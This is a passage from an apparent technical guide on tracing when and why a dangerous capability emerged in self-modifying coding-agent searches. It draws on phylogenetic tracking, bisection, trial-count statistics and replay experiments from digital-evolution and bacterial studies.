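Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution*, ran 20 simulations of 100 agents over 500 generations, with Phylotrack recording the true tree. They took sets of three solutions and checked whether the true tree and the tree rebuilt from tags agreed on which two were most closely related. The trees disagreed on 37% of the sets with eight 1-bit tags and on 2% with 64 tags. In the guide's much larger tests, the error hardly changed under the tilted and mixed rules when the population rose from 4,096 to 65,536.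 All these figures come from the group that developed the method, and from very simple agents with one parent each.

So far, the method has mainly been used on the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a chip the size of a dinner plate built for training AI models. One version has 850,000 processors, but each has only 48 kB of memory, and data can leave the chip only at its edges. *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (Moreno, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the first trials on this chip, in which a simulation on 562,500 processors completed a million generations in just under a minute. In separate tests on an emulator, tracking roughly halved the speed, from about 47,000 generations a second to 24,000. These agents did almost nothing except reproduce, so tracking should slow simulations of more complicated agents by a much smaller proportion.

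At that time, the bottleneck was building the tree afterwards, which took about an hour for the researchers' samples of 10,000 solutions. The program spent much of this time on deleted tags. When a column lacked a tag that older branches still had, the program had to look ahead along several branches to find the best fit, and it repeated this search for every new column. Singhvi and colleagues noticed that once one column lacks a tag, all the columns added later will lack it too. Their program therefore adds a permanent shortcut past the deleted tag. In a direct comparison on 10,000 solutions, this reduced the time from 15 minutes to 3 seconds. They also built two trees of a billion solutions each, which took 2.6 and 2.9 hours and up to 693 GB of memory. Nobody can check these trees' accuracy, because no exact record of those runs exists.

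*Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, August 2026) reports the latest results, from simulations on a newer chip with 883,350 processors. A population of 226 million agents evolved for 5 million generations in about ten minutes, with over a quadrillion births. The researchers copied agents off the chip throughout the run and kept 1.1 billion of them, or about one in every million born.

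During this work, part of the chip began to corrupt the data it exported, damaging about 0.03% of the extracted agents. A missing sample removes only one tip from the tree, so the researchers could exclude the affected area and carry on for two months. The rebuilt trees also helped them find a mistake in the simulation. Lines of descent should have wandered across the chip at random, but many ran from bottom to top because agents were migrating slightly more often in that direction.

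### What an approximate tree can answer

Hereditary stratigraphy is most useful for finding what else may have inherited a capability. Suppose an auditor traces E's capability to its ancestor D. E's column still contains D's tags, apart from the deleted ones, and so do the columns of all D's other descendants. The auditor can compare the tags in E's column up to D's generation with those of every living solution, and rule out any solution with a mismatch. Because of chance matches and deleted tags, some solutions that don't descend from D won't be ruled out. The auditor will test these unnecessarily, but won't miss any living descendant of D.

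Like an exact record of parents, the list does not show independent origins or code copied from other branches. The simple version of the method also does not work with crossover, though the project page *Robust Phylogenetic Inference over Parallel and Distributed Digital Evolution Systems* lists an extension to solutions with two parents.

An approximate tree can recover some dead branches if the explorer saves samples during the run, as the Cerebras simulations did. But at one sample in a million, the samples would probably miss a short-lived branch with a dangerous capability. They are also too sparse to show how often attempts failed.

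The tree can't show which change introduced the capability, because the tags are random numbers with no information about the code. The tree shows when lines split, but dating the capability itself requires the old versions. Moreno and colleagues point out that each layer of the column could also hold other data, such as the time or the solution's traits. However, thinning would delete these data along with the tag, and the full code of a coding agent is far too large to carry in every layer, so the explorer would have to store it separately.

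The 2024 guide by Moreno and colleagues recommends direct tracking whenever one central program runs the search, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It suggests hereditary stratigraphy for some other cases, including agents that people save and reuse in separate runs. This could become relevant to coding agents if people copy them and let the copies keep modifying themselves elsewhere. Each copy would still carry its column, even though no central tree would include it.

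## At which step did the capability appear?

In the six-version example, the auditor found when the capability appeared by running a probe on versions A, B, D and E. An auditor can do this with any explorer that kept the full code of every version, even if the explorer's own scores measured something else.

### Retesting the ancestors

The auditor restores each version on E's line of descent, along with the model, packages and permissions it originally ran with. The auditor should set the test and the pass mark before running anything, because it is tempting to adjust them after seeing the results.

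The auditor first tests A and E, the two ends of the line. If A passes, the capability was there before the search began, perhaps in the language model, so no edit introduced it. If E fails, the original finding may have been a fluke or depended on something that has since changed. The versions in between are worth testing only if A fails and E passes.

### How digital organisms evolved EQU

The classic reconstruction of this kind comes from Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population started as 3,600 copies of one program with 50 instructions, 15 for copying and 35 that did nothing. Whenever a program copied itself, each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another, and the copy had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction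 and a 5% chance of losing one.

Programs ran faster, and so reproduced faster, if they performed any of nine logic functions on 32-bit numbers. The hardest was EQU, which compares two numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their bits agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only built-in logic operation is "not and", and EQU takes at least five of these, plus instructions to move intermediate results. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. Performing EQU multiplied a program's speed by 32, while the simplest functions only doubled it.

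EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In one of them, the researchers traced the most common final program back to the original ancestor. Its line had 344 steps, counting only generations in which a child's code differed from its parent's, and EQU first appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 were improvements, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful.

Most of the harmful steps reduced the program's fitness (its expected rate of reproduction) by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these, step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers undid the step 110 mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability. An auditor who looked for the capability's origin only among the beneficial mutations would have missed this step.

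The first program with EQU differed from its parent by one mutation in 19 populations and by two in the other four. But most of the instructions that EQU needed were already in place. In the population they had traced, the researchers disabled each of the first EQU program's 60 instructions in turn, and EQU stopped working in 35 cases. Eight of these 35 instructions came from the original ancestor, and 26 of the other 27 had evolved before the final mutation. Knowing the step at which a capability appeared may therefore explain little about how it arose.

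Disabling instructions one at a time can also miss some that contribute to the capability. Another population's program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, fewer than the hand-written version, because backups took over when one part failed.

Lenski and colleagues also found that no particular intermediate was essential. Each of the eight simpler functions was missing from at least one of the 23 parents. The researchers then ran ten populations in each of 36 settings where one or two of the simpler functions earned nothing. EQU evolved at least once in every setting, and in 34% of these populations overall, compared with 46% when all the functions earned rewards. But when only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these tested more programs. The search needed some simpler functions to build on, but could do without any given one. (Whether a particular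 ancestor raised the odds is a separate question, which requires restarting the search.)

In *Evolution* (2003), a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema found the harmful steps less surprising than they look. Suppose a mutation that reduces fitness by a fraction s arises at rate μ₁. It lasts about 1/s generations, during which a second mutation that turns it into an advantage arises at rate μ₂. Successful pairs therefore arise at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s. Mutation rates are high enough for this to happen fairly often in Avida, but not in most living things. Archives that keep low scorers probably make it easier still to pass through harmful steps.

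### Measuring a line of descent

*Interpreting the Tape of Life* (Dolson, Lalejini and colleagues, 2020) defines measures for summarizing an ancestry without reading it step by step. Four of them are useful to an auditor.

| Measure | What it counts | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage length | Successive states on the line of descent | How many versions there are to test |
| Mutation accumulation | Changes along the line, and how many helped, harmed or made no difference | Whether the line went through setbacks |
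| Phenotypic volatility | How often behaviour changed along the line | Whether the capability may have come and gone |
| Depth of the most recent common ancestor | Steps from the start to the latest ancestor that all surviving solutions share | How much history the survivors have in common |

All the lineage measures depend on what counts as a state. In Dolson and colleagues' example, a line of eight individuals has four successive versions of the code, three successive behaviours and two values of one trait. As with Phylotrack's entries, an auditor can safely group versions by exact code, but not by score.

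Volatility is most informative when read alongside the number of distinct behaviours. If a line changed its behaviour 20 times but only ever had two behaviours, it was switching back and forth. The researchers built an Avida environment to encourage this switching. It alternated between rewarding NAND while punishing NOT and rewarding NOT while punishing NAND.

A high number of harmful steps in a lineage is not evidence that any of them mattered. In *Quantifying the tape of life* (2018), an earlier version of the work, the researchers evolved very simple organisms, each just a pair of numbers, for 5,000 generations. At a moderate mutation rate, about half the steps leading to the fittest organism were harmful, however strong the selection was.

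In the same experiments, stronger selection made the common ancestor more recent, while separate niches kept it close to the start. If a capability appeared before a recent common ancestor, any of the survivors could have inherited it. In an archive with many niches, the common ancestor may well be the starting version, which would make this measure of little help.

### Testing fewer versions

Programmers often use bisection to find the change that broke a program. Suppose a starting version lacks a capability and the last of 64 later versions has it. The auditor tests version 32. If it has the capability, the first version to have it is among versions 1 to 32, and otherwise it is among versions 33 to 64. Each test halves the range, so only one version is left after six tests.

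This works only if a capability, once gained, is never lost. Suppose that eight versions in a row have these results:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The auditor knows the results for versions 1 and 8, and tests version 4 (no), then 6 (yes), then 5 (no), so bisection gives version 6 as the origin. Version 6 did gain the capability, but version 2 had it first. The auditor would have no reason to test any side branches that started from versions 2 and 3.

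Losses like this are probably common. In 20 of Lenski and colleagues' 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one other function. EQU lasted because it was so valuable that programs without it died out, but a capability that an explorer doesn't score has no such protection. Pelleriti and colleagues found that coding agents also restore code they deleted earlier, so a capability may return after several versions without it. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AI companies' newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

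A reasonable compromise is to test every eighth version, then repeatedly halve the earliest interval in which the result changes from no to yes. For 64 versions, this takes about ten tests instead of six. It would still miss a capability that appeared and disappeared between two tested versions.

### How many trials does each version need?

EQU was easy to test for because an Avida program either outputs the right 32 bits or doesn't. An AI agent may succeed at an attack on one attempt and fail on the next, so the auditor has to compare success rates. To tell a rate p₁ from a higher rate p₂, the usual approximation for the number of trials per version is

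n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 5% and 15%, n is about 140. A jump from 5% to 60% takes only a dozen or so.

The auditor needs far fewer trials if versions without the capability never succeed, because then a single success shows that a version has it. A version with a 15% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 19 trials, and a version with a 5% rate needs 59 trials for the same chance. But a run of failures can't rule out a low success rate. Even after 140 straight failures, a rate of about 2% remains plausible, and somebody who could try 100 times at that rate would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

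Errors do more harm in bisection, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If the capability appeared in the first edit, all six tested versions have it. An auditor with an 80% chance of detecting it in each version has a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of getting all six right. Raising this to 95% when the rates are 5% and 15% takes about 335 trials per version.

Google's engineers face a similar problem with flaky tests, which sometimes fail when nothing is wrong. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that estimates the probability that each suspect change caused the failure and updates these probabilities after each test run. It next tests a version near the point where the running total of the probabilities reaches one half.

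In both Google's tests and a capability test, a success is reliable and a failure may be due to chance. But a capability should persist in later versions rather than earlier ones, so the update goes in the opposite direction, and a success is evidence that the capability first appeared in that version or an earlier one. Let P(i) be the probability that version i was the first to have the capability, and let r be the success rate of the versions that have it.

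- After a success at version k, set P(i) to zero for all versions later than k.
- After a failure at version k, multiply P(i) by 1 − r for version k and all earlier versions.
- Either way, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In the six-version example, the auditor knows that A lacks the capability and E has it, so the first version to have it was B, D or E. If each starts with a probability of one third, r is 15%, and D fails ten times in a row, the probability for E rises to 72%, and those for B and D fall to 14% each. A single success by D would then rule out E and leave B and D at 50% each.

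Henderson and colleagues compared the two methods on 13,600 test failures at Google. Their method was more accurate overall than bisection, even when bisection ran each test eight times. When a change really had broken the test, the difference was small: about 97.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for bisection with single runs. The difference was much larger in the roughly 40% of cases where the original failure was noise, so an auditor should also assign a probability to E's success being a fluke.

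Google also gives some changes a higher starting probability, for example those that touched files closely connected to the failing test. This saved test runs but didn't improve accuracy. An auditor could do the same for edits to the agent's command-line tools. None of this helps if the capability was lost and regained, because the method, like bisection, assumes that a capability persists once it appears.

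### Estimating untested versions from their relatives

An auditor checking 50 capabilities in 64 versions has 3,200 combinations to test, each with its own repeats. A method from evolutionary computing needs fewer tests because it fills the gaps with results from related versions. *Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation* (2023) proposes two ways to do this. Ancestor-based estimation gives an untested version the result of its nearest tested ancestor. Relative-based estimation searches outward through the whole tree, so it can also use results from side branches.

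Lalejini, Sanson and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime phylogenetic analysis enables extreme subsampling for test-based problems*, also used the ancestry to decide which tests to run. Each new program took the tests that its ancestors had taken least recently, which kept the estimates up to date. The researchers evolved programs for ten simple programming problems, each with 100 training tests. When each program took only one test, this method found a program that calculates greatest common divisors in 21 of 50 runs, while random testing without estimates never did. When each program took ten tests, the method generally did no better than random testing.

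The estimates were least accurate on problems where mutations seemed more likely to change a program's behaviour. *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning* (2024) also reports that the benefit varied by domain, this time for populations that evolve in competition with each other.

This is a serious limitation for dating a capability, because the estimates assume that children behave like their parents, and the auditor is looking for the step where they don't. If B failed the test and D is untested, ancestor-based estimation will predict that D fails too, so it will always put the origin at the next tested version. Relative-based estimation is no better here, since B and E are equally close to D and have opposite results.

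Estimates are more useful for deciding what to test next. If D passed, for example, its untested child F should be among the first to be tested. Lalejini and colleagues looked back at most eight steps and assumed the worst possible score if they found no tested ancestor. That is a sensible default in a search for good programs, but in an audit it would record an untested version as harmless, so the auditor should mark it as unknown instead.

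### Does the pass mark create the sudden onset?

A capability can grow gradually and still seem to appear all at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) counts a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, so a single lucky success is not enough. With the success rates from the earlier example (5% for B, 30% for D and 60% for E), B has a 2% chance of passing this test, D 47% and E 91%. Two auditors who used the same rule could easily disagree on whether the capability first appeared in D or E.

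Long tasks exaggerate the effect. If an attack requires an agent to complete ten stages, a version that completes each stage 70% of the time will succeed in 3% of its attempts. At 80% per stage it will succeed in 11%, and at 90% in 35%. The agent improved steadily, but an auditor who counted only complete attacks would see a late and rather sudden jump. Even EQU's sharp onset came under an all-or-nothing rule, since a program with 31 of the 32 bits right received no reward.

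Both problems are fairly easy to reduce. The auditor can report each version's success rate, with its margin of error, instead of a single date. For long tasks, the auditor can also give credit for partial progress. AISI does this with The Last Ones, a simulated network where AI agents attempt a cyberattack with 32 milestones.

### Could an earlier version have had the capability all along?

Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a system can do. Recent results suggest that weak elicitation could easily change when a capability seems to have appeared.

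One reason is the token budget, which limits how many word fragments a model can read and write as it works. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated that one recent model, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, had an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a human about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same estimated success rate on tasks that take a human about 4 hours. If an auditor tested B with the small budget and E with the large one, the capability could seem to appear between them when only the budget had changed.

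Larger budgets help much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets well above the usual. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge. They rose by only about 0.3 points on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and the medical benchmark HealthBench. On a suite of 71 cybersecurity tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. So if a model fails a test of a capability like breaking into a server, the budget may well have been too small.

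The same researchers found that letting models submit several answers raised their scores on Humanity's Last Exam by about 9 points when they got no feedback and by 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right. Someone attacking a real server usually finds out whether an attempt worked, so an auditor's test should give the agent that feedback too.

The harness also affects measured capability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Excluding runs affected by a software fault, the harness changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 points. When those runs were counted as failures, the gap was 14 points. One harness had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. Stronger models were not reliably less sensitive to the harness, so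 an auditor can't assume the problem will go away as models improve.

A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolves the agent's harness. If the auditor puts B's model into a better harness and the new agent breaks into the server, this shows what the model can do, but not what B could do. To find when the agent itself gained a capability, the auditor should run each version with its own code and give every version the same budget, number of attempts and feedback. A separate test with the best available harness can then show whether the model had the capability from the start.

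Thorough elicitation could take up to 7 billion tokens for a single version, assuming 140 trials at 50 million tokens each. But the auditor doesn't have to repeat the trials for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues logged how many tokens a model had used when it first reached its best score, so one long run also gave its results at all smaller budgets. An auditor who did this for A, B, D and E could find, for example, that D was the first version to break in with 2.5 million tokens, but that B could already do it with 50 million.

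## Which earlier steps made the capability likely?

In the six-version example, D was the first version to pass the probe, and its parent, B, had added a tool for holding a session open. But an edit that only renamed a variable could lie on the same line of descent, so an auditor needs an experiment to find out whether B's edit mattered. The auditor can undo the edit in a later version and retest that version, or restart the search many times from before and after the edit and count how often the capability evolves. The first experiment tests whether the later version still depends on the edit, and the second tests whether the edit made the capability more likely to evolve, so their results can disagree.

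### Undoing one change

In a reversion test, the auditor makes a copy of a later version that lacks one earlier change but is otherwise identical. Covert (2010), in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, did this systematically in Avida, the same software in which Lenski and colleagues had evolved EQU. Covert looked for harmful mutations on the lines of descent of 50 populations. For every descendant k that still carried such a mutation, a program built a twin without it and compared their fitness f:

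R = f(twin of k) / f(k)

If R is above 1, the mutation is still harmful. If R is 1, it makes no difference, and if R is below 1, it now benefits the organism. An auditor can calculate the same ratio using the success rate on the probe instead of fitness.

The 50 lines contained 22,263 mutations, of which 626 lowered fitness by more than 1% when they appeared. In 106 cases, later mutations made the harmful one beneficial and raised fitness above its level before the harmful mutation. Thirty-six of these harmful mutations were still present in the final programs.

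Covert closely examined one of the 36 harmful mutations. It reduced fitness by 9%, but two mutations later the program could perform EQU and had eight times its original fitness. Without the harmful mutation, the mutation that completed EQU would have reduced the program's fitness by 99%. A reversion test on the final program would therefore identify the harmful mutation as essential.

However, such a test can't show that the population needed this particular mutation to evolve EQU. Covert therefore restarted evolution 20 times from the program just before the harmful mutation and 20 times from the program just after it, and blocked all new harmful mutations. EQU evolved in none of the populations that started before the mutation and in all 20 that started after it. Covert then repeated the 20 restarts from the earlier program with harmful mutations allowed, and EQU evolved in 13 of them.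 All 13 passed through some harmful mutation, but only nine took the original route. Evolving EQU from the earlier program therefore required a harmful mutation, but not this particular one.

Covert ran the same comparison for all 36 mutations that the reversion tests had picked out as useful. In 11 cases, the populations that started with the harmful mutation reached significantly higher fitness. In the other 25, the mutation made no clear difference, though with only 20 restarts on each side, Covert could have missed some modest effects.

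Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, also compared normal populations with populations in which harmful mutations could not occur. The normal populations reached higher fitness, so harmful mutations mattered as a class, even though few mattered individually.

In the six-version example, the auditor would remove B's session tool from E and run the probe again. If E fails, it relies on that tool now, but the explorer might have written a similar tool at D if B had never existed. The auditor also needs to check that the altered E can still do ordinary coding tasks, because later edits may call the deleted function, and an agent that crashes on startup will fail the probe regardless of what the function did.

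### Restarting the search

A replay experiment restarts the search many times from stored ancestors, with the same settings but fresh random numbers. The potentiation of an ancestor is the probability that the capability evolves when the search restarts from it. If the capability evolves in k of n replays, the estimate is

potentiation ≈ k / n

Suppose the capability evolves in 3 of 50 replays from A and 24 of 50 from B. The estimated probabilities are 6% and 48%, so B's edit raised potentiation by 42 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The auditor could then say that B's edit made the capability much more likely, though not certain.

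If the capability had evolved in 30 of the 50 replays from A, deleting B and all its descendants would do little good, because the explorer would probably produce the capability again. The developers would have to change the explorer, the model or the tasks.

Replays also partly answer Sheth and colleagues, who argued that a change to an open-ended search sets off so many others that comparing the outcomes is uninformative. Their objection is a good one against comparing one altered run with one original. With 50 runs on each side, the accidents of individual runs largely average out, and any difference in success rates too large to be chance must come from the starting points. But the auditor must be able to recognize the capability in whatever form it evolves. Blount et al. (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, reviewed many evolution experiments and found that populations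 with the same start often reach similar fitness but differ more in their traits and genes. The auditor should therefore count a replay as a success if any version passes the probe, even if its code looks nothing like D's.

### Bacteria that learned to use citrate

Researchers first used replays from successive ancestors to explain an unexpected ability that evolved in a long-running experiment with *E. coli*. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the experiment. In 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory founded 12 nearly identical populations and began growing them on a small amount of glucose. The medium also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, bacteria in one population could use it.

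The ability might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations might have put it within reach. The laboratory had frozen samples of every population every 500 generations, so Blount could revive ancestors and let them evolve again. If one rare mutation was enough, early and late ancestors should have been equally likely to evolve the ability.

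Blount found no bacteria that could use citrate among 8.4 trillion cells of the original E. coli strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria sampled from the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria sampled from later generations evolved the ability significantly more often, though still rarely, so at least one earlier mutation must have made it more likely.

Blount then sequenced the genomes of 29 bacteria from different times. The mutation that produced the ability had copied a stretch of DNA, putting an unused citrate transporter under the control of a switch that is active when oxygen is present. The earlier mutations were harder to identify. Three branches had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the ability appeared, and all three contained bacteria that could evolve it, which suggests that several mutations had contributed. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018)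 wrote in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the full set of earlier events that had made the ability more likely was still unknown. An auditor may likewise find good evidence that a capability depended on earlier steps long before knowing which steps mattered.

The ability to use citrate has remained rare. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) noted that no further citrate users had arisen in the experiment after another 20 years.

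### Single mutations that changed the odds

Frozen samples taken 500 generations apart are too far apart to isolate one mutation. In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) used Avida to replay evolution from consecutive steps. Their organisms followed a path with left and right turns. Before each turn, a sensor gave one number for left and another for right. Both numbers were random and different for every organism, so no organism could inherit them. To follow the path without mistakes, an organism had to learn during its own life which number meant which turn.

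Ferguson and Ofria evolved 200 populations, and only 16 ended up with organisms that learned. In most of the others, the organisms made a wrong turn, detected the penalty and corrected the turn, without remembering the cue.

The researchers chose four of the 16 successful lines of descent and replayed them in two stages:

1. They restarted evolution 50 times from every 50th step, up to step 1,000. Each replay lasted only as long as the original run had left at that point.
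2. They found the stretch of 50 or 100 steps in which potentiation rose most, and restarted evolution 50 times from every step in it.

In each line, a single step raised potentiation by between 36 and 64 percentage points. Some of these steps contained two mutations.

| Step with the largest rise | Change in potentiation | Effect on fitness at the time | Steps until learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
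| 484 | rose to 92% | none | 53 |
| 104 | from 44% to 80% | beneficial | 91 |
| 279 | rose by 64 points | harmful | 26 |
| 548 | rose by 50 points | none | 8 |

With 50 replays per step, some apparent jumps will be noise. If the true potentiation stayed at 50% throughout, each step would have about a 0.6% chance of seeming to raise it by 25 points or more, and 100 steps would have almost an even chance of producing at least one such false jump. Rises of 36 points or more are very unlikely to be flukes, but the largest of many noisy differences tends to overstate the true rise. An auditor who finds a large jump should run a fresh set of replays on both sides of it before reporting its size.

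Potentiation can also fall along a line that eventually succeeds. In the first line in the table, a mutation at step 432 raised it above 50%, but by step 480 it was back at 20%. The organism had code that stored the cue for a left turn but did nothing with it, so there was no penalty when later mutations broke the code up. A replacement then had to evolve. The same could happen to an unused tool in a coding agent, so an auditor can't assume that each step on the way to a capability made it more likely.

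Ferguson and Ofria suggest three ways in which a mutation can raise potentiation. It may bring the ability within one or two mutations for the first time. It may make nearby versions of the ability more valuable, so that selection is more likely to keep them. Or it may open a longer route to the ability, which is still several mutations away. They found some support for all three. At step 548, for example, the number of pairs of mutations that would produce learning rose from under 800 to more than 100,000. But step 279 had the largest rise in potentiation, and there the number of nearby mutations that would produce learning fell.

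### Would anyone have noticed?

The steps in the table would have looked unremarkable at the time. Two had no effect on fitness. The beneficial one let the organism make a left turn earlier and so avoid an endless loop, which has no obvious connection with learning.

The harmful mutation at step 279 is the most worrying for an auditor. Just before it, the organism could learn some of the time, because its comparison of the two cues worked only when the left one was smaller. The mutation replaced this comparison with a better one, but the rest of the program could not yet use it, and the organism stopped learning altogether. A test for the ability would have shown it disappearing at the step that made its later evolution much more likely.

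Writing about the 2013 experiments, Covert likewise concluded that nobody could predict which harmful mutation would later prove useful. So if replays show that B's edit mattered, that is not evidence that the people who approved it were careless. Developers may do better to catch D by running the probe on every new version than to hope that a reviewer will predict what B will lead to.

Coding agents could be somewhat easier to oversee than Avida programs, because an edit to a coding agent often comes with a description of its purpose, while an Avida mutation only swaps one low-level instruction for another. A security expert who read that B could now hold a session open might well have thought of attacks on servers. But agents also need such tools for much of their ordinary work, so warnings based on edits like B's would probably include many false alarms.

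### When the cause is outside the line of descent

Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, applied the method to genetic programming, which evolves programs to solve a set task. The programs had to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only three of 1,000 populations found a perfect solution within 200 generations. For these three, the researchers saved the whole population at every generation and ran 100 replays from each generation up to the one in which the solution appeared, about 36,700 replays in all.

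In one population, potentiation jumped from 1% to 40% in a single generation, while the best program's score stayed at 75%. Almost every replay started eighteen generations before the solution appeared was successful. In a second population, potentiation rose from 5% to 62% just as the best score rose from 75% to 76%, an improvement few people would have thought important. In the third, potentiation fell for a while, then rose sharply almost when the solution appeared, so no earlier step stood out as preparation.

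Ferguson and Lalejini looked for the cause of the jump from 1% to 40% and found no mutation at that point on the main line of descent. Something else in the population must have changed, such as which other programs were present or how many copies each had, but the researchers did not find out what. An auditor who had kept only the line of descent could not have replayed this jump.

Something similar could easily happen in an archive. A good score for C might have diverted the explorer from B, or C's code might have been in the prompt for D and suggested the retries. To find such causes, the auditor has to restart the search from the whole archive.

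### What to restart from

Escondo and Ferguson (2026), in *Summarizing Populations*, measured how much the choice of starting material affects the results. They evolved populations of 1,000 organisms, each a string of 20 bits, aiming for the string with the highest fitness. They then replayed 461 successful populations from each of the first 25 generations in several ways, using replays from the complete population as the standard.

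| Starting material | Estimated potentiation, compared with the complete population |
|---|---|
| Copies of an ancestor on the final line of descent | consistently too high |
| Copies of the most common organism at the time | consistently too low |
| Random sample of the population | slightly too low on average, with wide variation in small samples |

The first error comes from choosing which organism to replay in hindsight. A promising new organism starts as one among a thousand and may well die out before it has any descendants. A replay that fills the population with copies of it removes this risk. Copying the most common organism causes the opposite error, because it leaves out rare organisms that might have become important. Escondo and Ferguson conclude that studies like Ferguson and Ofria's probably overestimate potentiation, and that replays from single bacteria, as in the citrate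 experiment, probably underestimate it. They tested only one simple kind of search, so the size of the error could be quite different in other kinds.

An audit should restart the search from the full archive, because in the original search B had to compete with A and C to be chosen as a parent. If the audit restarted from B alone, every new version would descend from B, and the results would not show how likely the original search was to produce the capability. An archive of coding agents is small enough to restore in full, so there is little reason to take a sample.

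The auditor can also measure B's contribution directly by running two sets of replays, one from the archive containing A, B and C and one from the same archive without B. Ferguson and Lalejini use the term "engineered replay" for a replay from a state that never existed, such as the archive without B, and recommend running engineered replays alongside replays of the real history. If the capability evolves in 40% of replays with B and 35% without it, B hardly mattered because the explorer had other routes. If the rate without B is only 2%, B was a stepping stone to the capability.

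### Changes that work only together

Two edits may each do nothing alone and a great deal together. To separate the effects of B's session tool and D's retries, the auditor could build four agents from A's code and run the probe on each. The results might look like this:

| | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| **Without sessions** | 0% | 1% |
| **With sessions** | 5% | 30% |

Adding retries raises the success rate by 1 point without sessions and by 25 points with them. Retries therefore have no fixed share of the capability, because their effect depends on whether sessions are present. An auditor who started with both edits in place (bottom right) and undid only one at a time would find that removing sessions lowers the success rate by 29 points and removing retries lowers it by 25, which adds up to more than the whole capability.

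Covert found a case like this among the replays described above. Three populations reached EQU through a combination of three mutations, one of which had seemed neutral when it appeared. Undoing any of the three destroyed the ability. Two of the mutations reduced fitness by more than half when they occurred without the others.

Edits can also hide each other's effects, as the backups in Lenski and colleagues' programs did, so the auditor may have to undo several together. Testing every combination takes 4 agents for two edits, 64 for six and 1,024 for ten. With 50 replays of each combination, six edits would require 3,200 replays, so in practice the auditor has to pick a few suspicious pairs from the code.

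### What replays would cost

Escondo and Ferguson could run 176 million replays because each took a fraction of a second. Coding agents are far slower. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 at the time. Fifty replays from each of 20 ancestors make 1,000 runs. At full length, these would cost about $22 million and take about 20 weeks, even if the auditor could run 100 at once. Switching to a newer and cheaper model wouldn't solve this, because it would change the search the auditor is trying to replay.

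Several methods can reduce the computation needed. The estimates below assume that the 20 ancestors entered the archive at even intervals during the run.

| Design | Replays | Run-weeks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every replay at full length | 1,000 | 2,000 | $22 million |
| Each replay only as long as the original run had left | 1,000 | 1,050 | $11.6 million |
| The same, coarse first and then fine | 400 | 420 | $4.6 million |
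| A single edit per replay | 1,000 | 25 | $0.3 million |

Ferguson and Lalejini recommend the rule in the second row, under which each replay ends at the same point as the original run. Later ancestors therefore have less time to evolve the capability, so their potentiation will tend to fall even if nothing important has changed. Ferguson and Lalejini note that the original citrate replays instead all ran for about 3,700 generations. Running every replay for the same time makes it easier to compare two ancestors, but running each for only the time remaining better matches what could have happened in the original run.

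In the coarse-to-fine design, the auditor replays every fourth ancestor, five in all, and then the three ancestors in the gap where potentiation rose most. Ferguson and Lalejini warn that this can miss a brief rise and fall. In the line with the jump at step 484, for example, the coarse replays showed potentiation of 20% at step 400, 44% at step 450 and 84% at step 500, which looks like steady progress. Only the fine replays showed that it had risen above 50% and fallen back to 20% in between.

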